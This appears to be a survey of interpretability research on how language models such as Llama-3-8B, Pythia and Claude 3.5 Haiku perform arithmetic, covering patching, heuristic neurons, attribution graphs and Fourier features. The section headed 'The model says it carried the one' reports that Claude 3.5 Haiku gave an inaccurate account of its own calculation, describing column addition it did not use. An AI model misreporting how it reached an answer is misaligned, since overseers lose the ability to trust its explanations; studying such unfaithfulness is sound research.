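Llama prompts start with a special beginning-of-sequence token that has no content. When Mamidanna and colleagues blocked attention to it, performance collapsed, so they kept attention to it open in every layer. Many heads put much of their attention weight on this token, a pattern called an attention sink.

The first token cannot supply an operand, because its state is the same in every prompt. A more likely explanation is that the softmax makes each head's weights add up to one, even when there is no relevant information to retrieve. A head that puts its weight on the first token writes the same, often small, vector every time. A head that can read only its own position has to give that position its full weight, so it writes a vector that later layers don't normally receive.

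### Patching three-digit sums layer by layer

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patched activations in the intact network. The model was again Llama-3-8B, with prompts of the form "Calculate: 142+435 = " and answers from 200 to 999, each a single token. After a given layer, Yan replaced either the state at the last token or the states at all other positions with those from a source prompt. Yan counted a patch as successful only if the model then gave the source prompt's exact sum.

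| States taken from the source prompt | After layers 0 to 16 | After layers 17 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0% | 100% |
| All other positions | about 99% | about 0% |

Suppose the source is "313+220", with answer 533, and the base is "142+435", with answer 577. Copying the source's last-token state into the base run after layer 16 may not produce 533, because attention in a later layer still reads 142 and 435 from their own positions. After layer 17, later layers read nothing from those positions that affects the answer, so the last token's state determines the output and replacing the operands' states has no effect.

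As with the patch from "13+20=" into "42+20=", the switch shows when the model moves the operands, not when it adds them.

Yan then set the output of attention to zero at every position, from a chosen layer to the end. The paper's text and table differ by one layer on the result. According to the text, removing attention from layer 17 onwards is harmless, but the table gives an accuracy of about 0% without attention in layers 17 to 32 and at least 99.9% without it in layers 18 to 32. The patching results support the table. If the last token's state is insufficient after layer 16 and sufficient after layer 17, the attention in layer 17 must have brought in what was missing.

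Yan counts layers from one and Mamidanna and colleagues count from zero, so Yan's layer 17 is their layer 16, the second of their two transfer layers. The two studies agree on where the transfer ends, but less on where it starts. Mamidanna and colleagues found the first transfer layer important even for sums of two numbers. If that layer had already brought one operand to the last token, replacing all the other positions just after it should have left a mismatched pair of operands, yet Yan reports a success rate of about 99% up to that point. That figure summarises 17 rows of results, so it may hide a lower rate in the last row, and the two studies also used different prompts.

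Yan's ablation supports the attention-sink explanation, at least for the last 15 layers. Setting attention to zero also removes whatever the heads take from the first token, and the model still adds almost perfectly. The later layers don't need the first token's content, but forcing their heads to move its attention weight to other tokens disrupts addition.

### Changing one digit of the answer

Stronger evidence that the last token eventually holds a result comes from editing its state. Yan's worked example is a sum of 423 whose tens digit is to change from 2 to 5. The target is

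423 + (5 − 2) · 10 = 453

Yan first computes a direction for each tens digit, using only sums with the same hundreds digit. The direction u(5) is the average last-token state for answers from 450 to 459, minus the average for all other answers in the 400s, scaled to length one. The direction u(2) comes from the answers 420 to 429 in the same way. The edit is

h′ = h − β · u(2) + α · u(5)

at the last token of one layer after the transfer, and the remaining layers run as usual. Yan chose the strengths α and β on a small set of examples and then kept them fixed. Only 453 counts as a success, so an output of 450 or 553 would be a failure.

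Edits of this kind worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit, but mostly failed when Yan reused directions from sums with a different hundreds digit. The model seems to represent "tens digit 5" differently in the 400s and the 700s. The two sets of directions are nearly rotated copies of each other. After Yan applied the fitted rotation, the edits largely worked again, while a random rotation did not help. A similar pattern holds for the sum of the units digits when the tens digits change. The average cosine similarity between matching directions fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28, but was 0.99 or higher after rotation.

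Each direction averages over many operand pairs that give the same answer digit, so most information about particular operands cancels. An edit that changes one digit and leaves the other two alone therefore suggests that the last token's state contains the answer's digits in a form that can be changed separately.

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to distinguish sums within a narrow range, such as 500 to 509. Their accuracy was close to chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was near 100% from layer 19. The correct sum did not become the logit lens's top prediction until somewhere between layers 23 and 31. If both measures are right, the model adds within a few layers of receiving the operands and uses the remaining layers to prepare the output. But a linear probe can do part of an addition itself, so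 layer 19 is only a rough estimate of where the model has computed the sum.

### Whether the full model takes the same route

A reduced model shows which connections are sufficient, but not whether the full model uses them. Suppose Llama-3-8B normally adds 42 and 20 at the position of "20", and the last token gets 62 from there. CAMA blocks this route, but the model might still copy 42 and 20 separately to the last token and add them there. Faithfulness would then be high even though the reduced model was using a mechanism that is normally a backup.

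As a first step towards testing this, Mamidanna and colleagues took the otherwise unmodified model and blocked the last token from reading the operands and operators in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. The full model also relied on layer 13 for A−B+C and A−B−C, even though the reduced model has no transfer in that layer and still scores 0.995 on A−B−C.

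They also removed heads from the two transfer layers, starting with the least important. Five of the 64 heads were enough to keep 95.5% accuracy on three-number sums in the reduced model and 98.8% in the full one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested these five heads further. They needed reference explanations against which to grade AI agents, so they worked out by hand what each head does in the full Llama-3-8B, using 99 sums that it answers correctly. Three heads do most of the work:

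| Head | Operand it mainly reads | Accuracy without the head | Accuracy without only its link to that operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | A | 19.2% | 10.1% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | B | 37.4% | 46.5% |
| Layer 15, head 3 | C | 74.7% | 87.9% |

The result for A is strong evidence against the staged route. The position of "42" cannot contain information about 20 or 15. If the last token normally got 62 from the position of "20", cutting its direct link to "42" should have little effect, but doing so reduces accuracy to 10.1%. Replacing the head's output with its output for a different first number changed the answer to match that number in 98% of prompts. Nearly all of the first operand's influence therefore passes through one head that reads the operand from its own position.

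Head 3 has two backups for the third operand, which a test that removed one head at a time would have missed. Removing only head 31 in layer 15 has little effect, leaving accuracy at 98.0%. But with head 3 already removed, removing head 31 lowers accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%, and then removing head 1 in layer 16 lowers it to 12.1%.

For plain sums, the full model appears to calculate in the same way as the reduced model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also concludes that Llama calculates at the last token when it adds to weekdays and months. A later section covers that work and the layer-18 neurons involved. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model calculates at the last token because of how it is trained. It learns at each position to predict the next token, and at "20" the next token is "+" or "=", which 62 does not help to predict. Other arrangements are possible, and the section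 on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 examines whether models can do part of the calculation at content-free tokens after a question.

### Partial sums that can be read but may not be used

Even if the whole sum happens at the last token, the model could add two numbers first and the third afterwards. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) looked for such partial sums in Pythia-12B in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts contained a solved example followed by a question, such as "1+3+4=8. 6+6+3=". They applied the logit lens at every layer and position and checked whether the top token was a partial sum from the example, in this case 1+3 or 3+4.

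Both partial sums appeared, mainly in late layers and at the two "=" signs. At the best sites, the first partial sum was the top token in about 20% of cases and the second in about 25%, compared with about 40% for the full sum. The numbers went only up to 20, so a random number from that range would match about 5% of the time.

The partial sums can be reconciled with the idea that the model does not work in stages. They appear at "=", where calculation at the last token would put them, and not at the operands. Adding three numbers in stages needs only one partial sum, so finding both suggests that at least one is a by-product. Polyakov and colleagues conclude that these sums do not drive the answer to the question. Information from the example reaches the question's "=" in the middle layers, before the partial sums become readable.

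The example seems to supply mostly the expected format. Polyakov and colleagues selected questions that Pythia answered correctly with the example and incorrectly without it. When they changed the example's answer from "8" to "15", accuracy fell from 100% to 37.4%. When they changed it to "eight", which is correct but spelled out, accuracy fell to 30.6%. They also averaged the outputs of selected heads over many prompts with examples and added the resulting vector to prompts without one. For questions in numerals, this raised Pythia's accuracy by 15.7 percentage points, as much as a real example did. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 30% to 55%, compared with 76.7% for a real example. An average over many prompts can thus carry much of the information about the task that the model needs. CAMA also relies on this. Polyakov and colleagues also found that the question's operands move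 to "=" in layers 14 to 16 of the same Llama model, close to the layers that Mamidanna and colleagues identified.

Partial results are easier to find in some other settings. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, the intermediate result became the logit lens's top token in 63.6% of 4,401 prompts. This happened between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP. The finding shows that an MLP makes the intermediate result readable, but not that later layers use it.

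The logit lens can also show partial sums that mean little. Khan and colleagues found that the last MLP in Llama-3-8B raises the logit of the correct answer by 15.7 on average, but it also raises the logits of the three pair sums by about 14.5 and of the single operands by about 15. This MLP promotes many numbers connected with the prompt, and removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Removing two late attention heads that seemed to predict the answer under the lens did not lower accuracy.

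*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested whether a model carries an intermediate result forward. One equation gives b as the sum or difference of two digits, another gives a as k plus or minus b, and Qwen2.5-7B has to state a immediately. Merin replaced the states at all five positions between b's equation and the last token, in every layer, with those from a problem with a different b. If those positions carried b, the answer should have changed to match, but it did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the states at an operand's own token changed the answer in 88% to 90% of cases. A probe at the last token could still read b with up to 58% accuracy. In a related test, the patched positions passed on the other problem's complete answer in 8% of cases, mostly through "=", so the model may sometimes start computing the answer slightly before the last token.

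### How much later layers build on earlier results

The last token of Llama-3-8B has about 15 layers left when the operands arrive, enough for several steps in sequence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether models use their layers that way. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the state at a single token, after a given layer, with an uninformative average. For an arithmetic prompt, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, where they all stopped mattering together. They argue that if the model calculated in stages, the numbers needed for later steps should have mattered for longer.

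That argument doesn't rule out the last token adding the numbers one pair at a time, because erasing their original positions has no effect once they have all reached that token.

Their layer-skipping experiment comes closer to the question. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again without layer s, and measured how much this changed what each later layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. With c(ℓ) for the normal contribution and c̄(ℓ) for the contribution when layer s is missing, the measure is

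change = ‖c(ℓ) − c̄(ℓ)‖ / ‖c(ℓ)‖

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama-3.1-70B on ten school word problems. Skipping a layer changed the contributions of later layers considerably in the first half of the model, but only a little in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the output, so the later layers matter but depend little on one another. In a comparison with 20 questions per level of difficulty, harder problems did not shift the work to deeper layers. The architecture allows such a shift, since small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps.

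When Llama-3-8B computes a sum, the operands reach the last token only around the middle of the network, so the addition has to happen after that. Describing the second half of the network as refining a prediction therefore seems too weak for sums. Refinement and late addition are compatible if the addition is mostly parallel. Several MLPs could each read the operands and push the output towards the right answer, without waiting for one another's results.

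Khan and colleagues found that removing the MLP in layer 20 of Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on three-number sums from 100% to 73.7%. The MLP's output responds about equally to all three operands, but the logit lens shows neither the answer nor any of the pair sums in it. The simplest explanation is that the MLP prepares something that later layers turn into the answer, which would make the addition at least partly sequential rather than purely parallel.

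## Neurons with partial rules: addition in Llama-3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Once the operands have reached the last token, the MLPs there perform most of the remaining computation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in those MLPs, mainly in Llama-3-8B, and sorted them by the sums that activate them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59.

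Both studies found many units that each narrow down the answer, for example to a rough size or a last digit. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic without an algorithm. Their evidence counts against column addition with carries, but partial rules can also be the steps of an algorithm.

### From layers to neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used questions such as "226−68=", with no solved examples, covering all four arithmetic operations. Operands ran from 0 to 300, and every answer was a single token. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, patched every attention head and MLP at every position, and scored the patches with the same indirect-effect measure that Stolfo and colleagues used.

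As in the earlier studies, MLPs at the last token had a strong effect from the middle of the network onwards. Two of the important heads, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, also carry operands in the three-number sums that Khan and colleagues studied. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token and only from layer 16 on.

Next, they patched the neurons in these later MLPs one at a time and ranked them by average effect, separately for each operation. To check how many neurons the model needs, they kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the others with their averages. With NL for the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, they define

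faithfulness = [NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)] / [NL(model) − NL(nothing)]

where "nothing" is the model with every component replaced by its average. A circuit with whole MLPs scored 0.96 on average. It needed only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, but 20 for multiplication. Faithfulness stayed high with just 200 neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total.

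This measure is lenient. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, NL is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer. The result shows that a small share of neurons supplies most of the push towards the correct answer, but not that the reduced model gets as many questions right as the full model.

### Matching neurons to rules

To find out what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activation at "=" for every pair of operands and plotted the values on a square grid. A neuron that responds to results in a certain range produces a diagonal band, and one that responds to a property of a single operand produces stripes. They used these plots to define families of rules by hand: a number lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or has certain digits, or the two operands are equal. For division, they added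 a family for neurons that promote a few unrelated results.

They then matched neurons to rules automatically. If a rule covers k of the operand pairs, the program takes the k pairs that activate the neuron most and computes

score = (pairs that appear in both lists) / k

A neuron matches the rule if the score reaches 0.6, and it can match several rules. For neurons that promote answers directly, the program first multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. Here are four of the addition neurons they describe, checked against 42+20:

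| Neuron in Llama-3-8B | A rule it matched | Some numbers it promotes | Does the rule cover 42+20=62? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | The result's tens digit is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 | Yes |
| Layer 31, no. 9208 | The result is between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 | No |
| Layer 17, no. 1463 | An operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | 2, 542, 792, 979, 372 | Yes, because of 42 |
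| Layer 16, no. 10226 | The first operand is at most 50 | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873 | Yes |

The layer-31 neurons directly promote suitable answers. The layer-16 neuron promotes a jumble of numbers, so its output is probably useful mainly to later layers. Neurons in the first MLP apply similar partial rules at the operands. For instance, one responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers ending in 8.

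The program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. This figure probably overstates how exact the rules are. "The first operand is even" covers about half of all pairs, so a neuron unrelated to this rule would score about 0.5. A score of 0.6 is much stronger evidence for a narrow rule, such as a range of 30 results, than for a broad one. The program also tried many rules, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number.

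Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same threshold to 784 Llama-3-8B neurons that matter for addition in symbols, code and word problems. They could label 594 of them (76%). Nearly four fifths of the labels for plain sums concerned the result, not the operands.

### Adding 42 and 20 by vote

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each rule slightly raises the logits of the answers that satisfy it, and the correct answer gets the highest logit because it satisfies the most rules. Suppose 42 and 20 activate neurons for four simplified rules, and each rule adds one point to every number that satisfies it.

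| Candidate | Between 55 and 75 | Tens digit is 6 | Remainder 2 after division by 5 | Even | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 72 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 162 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 52 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 62 satisfies all four rules, although each rule also allows other numbers. If each vote adds 3 to a logit, the model assigns 62 about 20 times the probability of any number with three votes. 62 would tie with 72 without the tens-digit rule, and with 162, 262 and every other three-digit number ending in 62 without the range rule. In the real model, the votes differ in strength and many more neurons contribute.

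### Removing a rule's neurons

If this account is right, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly lower accuracy on the questions that the rule covers. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons to zero and tested 100 questions that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the covered questions, and by less on the others. They give two reasons why many answers remained correct: other rules still support the correct answer, and some neurons don't fire on every question their rule covers.

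For each question, they also listed the rules that should apply, removed the neurons that best matched those rules, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. Removing the neurons for the applicable rules did much more damage in all four models they studied, which included Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

These tests show that the labels help predict which neurons matter for a given question. They are weaker evidence that the rules work independently, because removing a neuron will generally do the most harm where it is most active, whether it contributes to the answer separately or performs one step of a coordinated calculation.

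Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the model's mistakes. However, the total contribution towards the correct answer was slightly smaller for the questions it got wrong.

### How the rules develop in training

A model might learn another method and then discard it, leaving a bag of rules, or the two might coexist. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest they judged good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000.

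The final neurons took on their rules gradually. At each training checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final rule accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution to performance. Removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues argue that these results make a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

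The evidence suggests that no second set of neurons was doing the arithmetic. But it doesn't show whether the rule neurons together carry out an algorithm, because removing them would disable such an algorithm too. Pythia is also a weak test case, because its final version answered only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions correctly. It may not have learned a method that a better model would.

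### Attribution graphs

Neurons are awkward units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore study a replacement model, in which a large set of more specialised units, called features, stands in for the MLP neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream that the features in layer ℓ read, their activations are

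f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

where E(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The features of layer ℓ and all earlier layers together estimate the MLP's output:

estimated output(ℓ) = Σ D(k, ℓ) · f(k), summed over layers k up to ℓ

Training adjusts the matrices E and D so that the estimates match the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of about 235 are active at each token.

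For a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the estimates miss, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the original run. One feature's direct effect on another is then a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to feature t is the sum of all such effects, including those from tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph shows features as nodes and effects as arrows, leading from the prompt to the answer. The researchers remove the weaker nodes and arrows, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They also group similar features by hand.

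A graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about how the original model works. The researchers test these hypotheses by changing features' contributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### Two routes to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". To label the features active at "=", the researchers plotted their activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons.

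One route estimates the size of the result. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other route works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding such a number. The next feature responds when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to looking up 6+9 in a memorised addition table.

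The two routes combine in features for sums ending in 95, which lead to the answer. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The graph also contains a route of intermediate precision, so the division into two routes is a simplification.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by reversing the sign of the activations of selected features. Reversing the last-digit features of either operand suppressed the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features of the operands did the opposite. This is good evidence that the routes are largely separate.

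The answers fit this account less well. Reversing the feature for the final 6 made the model output 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit but left the tens digit unchanged. Reversing the feature for the final 9 produced 91, although the same pattern would give 92, with the last digit coming from 6+6. Reversing the table-lookup feature spread the probability over a range of about five numbers.

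### The model says it carried the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer the sum in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Their graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as their graph for the bare sum.

In the graph, 6 and 9 do lead to a 5, so that part of the description is roughly right. But the model gets the 9 in 95 by combining the last digit with an estimate of the whole sum, not by adding the tens and a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through a separate process that need not follow the textbook method. Someone who read only the explanation would see a correct sum and a valid method, and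 could not tell that the model had used a different one.

This is a single exchange, and the model produced its explanation in later passes through the network than its answer. The exchange shows that the model can misdescribe its own calculation, but not how often it does so.

### What the replacement model leaves unexplained

The features don't fully reproduce the original MLPs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Error nodes make up the difference, but they have no inputs, so researchers can't trace where their contribution came from. Some of the addition may take place in this untraced part of the computation.

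The graphs also take attention as given. They show that information from "36" and "59" reached "=", but not why the heads read those positions. This omission may be minor for addition, because the heads' task is fairly simple. Ameisen and colleagues found that in other tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, the same omission hides the most interesting part of the computation.

Even if the replacement model matched the original model's activations perfectly, it could still use a different mechanism. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The experiments on 36+59 avoid part of this problem because they measure the original model's answer. But they still hold attention fixed, and the researchers typically choose the range of layers where a change has the largest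 effect.

A feature can write to every later layer, so one feature may replace a chain of similar neurons spread across several layers. This makes the graph easier to read but less exact about where each step occurs. The graph is therefore more reliable evidence that the two routes combine at the last token than that they combine in any particular layer.

Goodfire's replication of the GPT-2 year-comparison study suggests that features and neurons can also divide a task differently. The feature with the most influence on one of the likely answers promoted large years regardless of the start year, unlike the neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied. It would promote 62 even if the start year ended in 90.

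Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The 36+59 case is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add this way, but weaker evidence of how much of its arithmetic it does this way.

### Whether partial rules can form an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues interpret the rules as a bag of heuristics rather than a robust method such as the column addition that children learn. The rules overlap, vary in strength and sometimes fail to fire, which supports this reading. Llama-3-8B also gets 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, whereas a correctly executed algorithm would make no mistakes. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports separate evidence from multi-digit multiplication. Models learned the first and last digits of the product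 quickly but struggled with the middle ones, which depend on more of the input. It concludes that models learn increasingly complex shortcuts rather than the multiplication algorithm.

However, combining a size estimate with an exact last digit is a general method, because it works for any sum if the estimate is close enough. Column addition also relies on a memorised table for single digits. Ameisen and colleagues found that the rules are connected in a sequence, from properties of the operands through table lookups to increasingly precise properties of the sum, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics".

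They also give a mathematical reason why the order matters. Suppose a neuron reads both operands directly and fires when its input is above zero. The input is a contribution from the first operand plus one from the second plus a constant, so

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

because each side contains the same four contributions. If the neuron fires for 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so the neuron must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4. It can't respond to all sums of 5 and to no others. A feature for an exact sum therefore needs an intermediate step, such as the table lookup for 6 and 9. Llama's neurons multiply two such inputs together, which loosens the restriction, so the argument is less strict for them.

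The table lookups also appear outside plain sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6+9 active in a list of references, where the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal dates from about 1960, so the year is 1959+36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9+9 changed the prediction to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4+5 promoted 9 as an answer and also contributed to the steps leading to 27. Because these features work in several calculations, they look more like components of a procedure than shortcuts for particular questions.

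The rules could also be parts of a single, more regular calculation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three models, which are the same as or closely related to those discussed here, add numbers as angles on circles. A neuron that responds to every fifth number could belong to such a system, and the next section examines this possibility in Llama-3.1-8B. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely complementary, but some of the features they report, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit a periodic description.

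The labels alone are not enough to choose between these readings because, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, they chose rule families that people can recognise. They also note that models with one token per digit might work differently, since column addition depends on separate digits. For a related task, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) instead defines the candidate shortcuts and the correct rule in advance and measures which best predicts the model's behaviour. This still cannot rule out exact computation, which the paper notes may coexist with shortcuts in one model.

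A model's addition errors could help show which mechanism it uses. If it combines an estimate with an exact last digit, a poor estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly 10, such as 85 for 36+59. If many loosely related rules each contribute to the answer, the errors should be more varied and depend on which rules are weak for a particular sum.

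## Adding months and numbers: 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B

When language models get a sum wrong, they often miss by a multiple of 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such misses made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-4's. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its errors are multiples of 10 or 100. A model would make such errors if it combined an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum's size.

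Fourier features would make that possible. A Fourier feature encodes a number n as a point on a circle,

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so the point returns to the same place every T numbers. With a period T of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, and the circle gives the last digit but nothing about size. With a period of 100, every number from 0 to 99 has its own point, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them.

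In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B uses such circles to answer questions like "What month is six months after August?". They concluded that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. They traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token.

### 6+8 on several circles

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping full turns:

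| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Remainder it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |

These three results fit 14, but they also fit 4, 24 and every other number that ends in 4. Longer periods have to decide between those. If the output vectors of the number tokens contain the same circles, each circle adds an amount proportional to cos(2π(m − 14)/T) to the logit of a candidate m. With equal weights, the scores are:

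| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 2.28 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 3.19 |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

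The sums in the month questions run from 2 to 36. Within that range, 14 scores highest and 34 second highest. The number 114 ties with 14 because all these periods divide 100, and adding a circle of period 100 would not break the tie.

In exact arithmetic, periods 2 and 5 would be redundant, since the last digit determines both remainders. Zhou and colleagues explain that short periods help in practice because a model can't place a number precisely on a large circle. It can use the large circle to favour roughly the right numbers and the small ones to choose among them. The scores of 13 and 14 differ by only 0.01 on the circle of period 50, but by 2 on the circle of period 2.

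### Earlier evidence for the circles

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on sums until it answered 99.7% correctly. They filtered out components with either long or short periods, divided at about 10, from the outputs of its attention layers or its MLPs. Removing long periods from the MLPs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing short periods from attention reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing short periods from the MLPs alone lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Attention therefore seems to compute much of the last digit in GPT-2-XL, whereas Feucht and colleagues attribute this computation to MLP neurons in Llama.

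The circles appear to come from training on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on sums alone, it developed no short-period circles and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained this way, but 100% when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed.

Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number from its own circle of ten points. In Llama 3 8B, these probes recovered every digit of 91% of unseen numbers. Probes that read the whole number from a single large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva also moved one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, in prompts such as "375+0=". The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, although about half of its answers came close, so the digit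 circles only partly control the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for size, a shape they call a generalised helix. For an operand a, they fitted the state as

h = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

with C a fitted matrix. In GPT-J, patching in the real state of the operand raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34, and patching in the fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then appeared to turn the helices of the two operands into a helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs do this. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in their other two models, and suggested that Llama's different type of MLP might be the reason. Feucht and colleagues studied exactly that model and examined the neurons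 of one such MLP.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and on plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. The model got 65.3% of the month questions and 97.2% of the sums right.

Llama arranges the months in a circle at the position of the month's name, but two findings count against the idea that it answers month questions by moving around such a circle, as small transformers trained only on modular addition roughly do. First, the model got every question right when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when it had to wrap past December, and a rotation would not produce this difference. Second, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although patching showed that the answer was already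 available there by layer 18 (counting from zero).

Patching whole states showed that the number of months reaches the last token at layer 15. The starting month arrives by about layer 18, slightly later than the transfer ends in plain sums. To find out what happens next, the researchers had to change the starting month and the number of months separately within a single state.

### Distributed alignment search

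Replacing the whole state at the last token changes everything in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a small subspace that contains just one quantity. With h_o for the state in the base prompt and h_c for the state in the source prompt, the patched state is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

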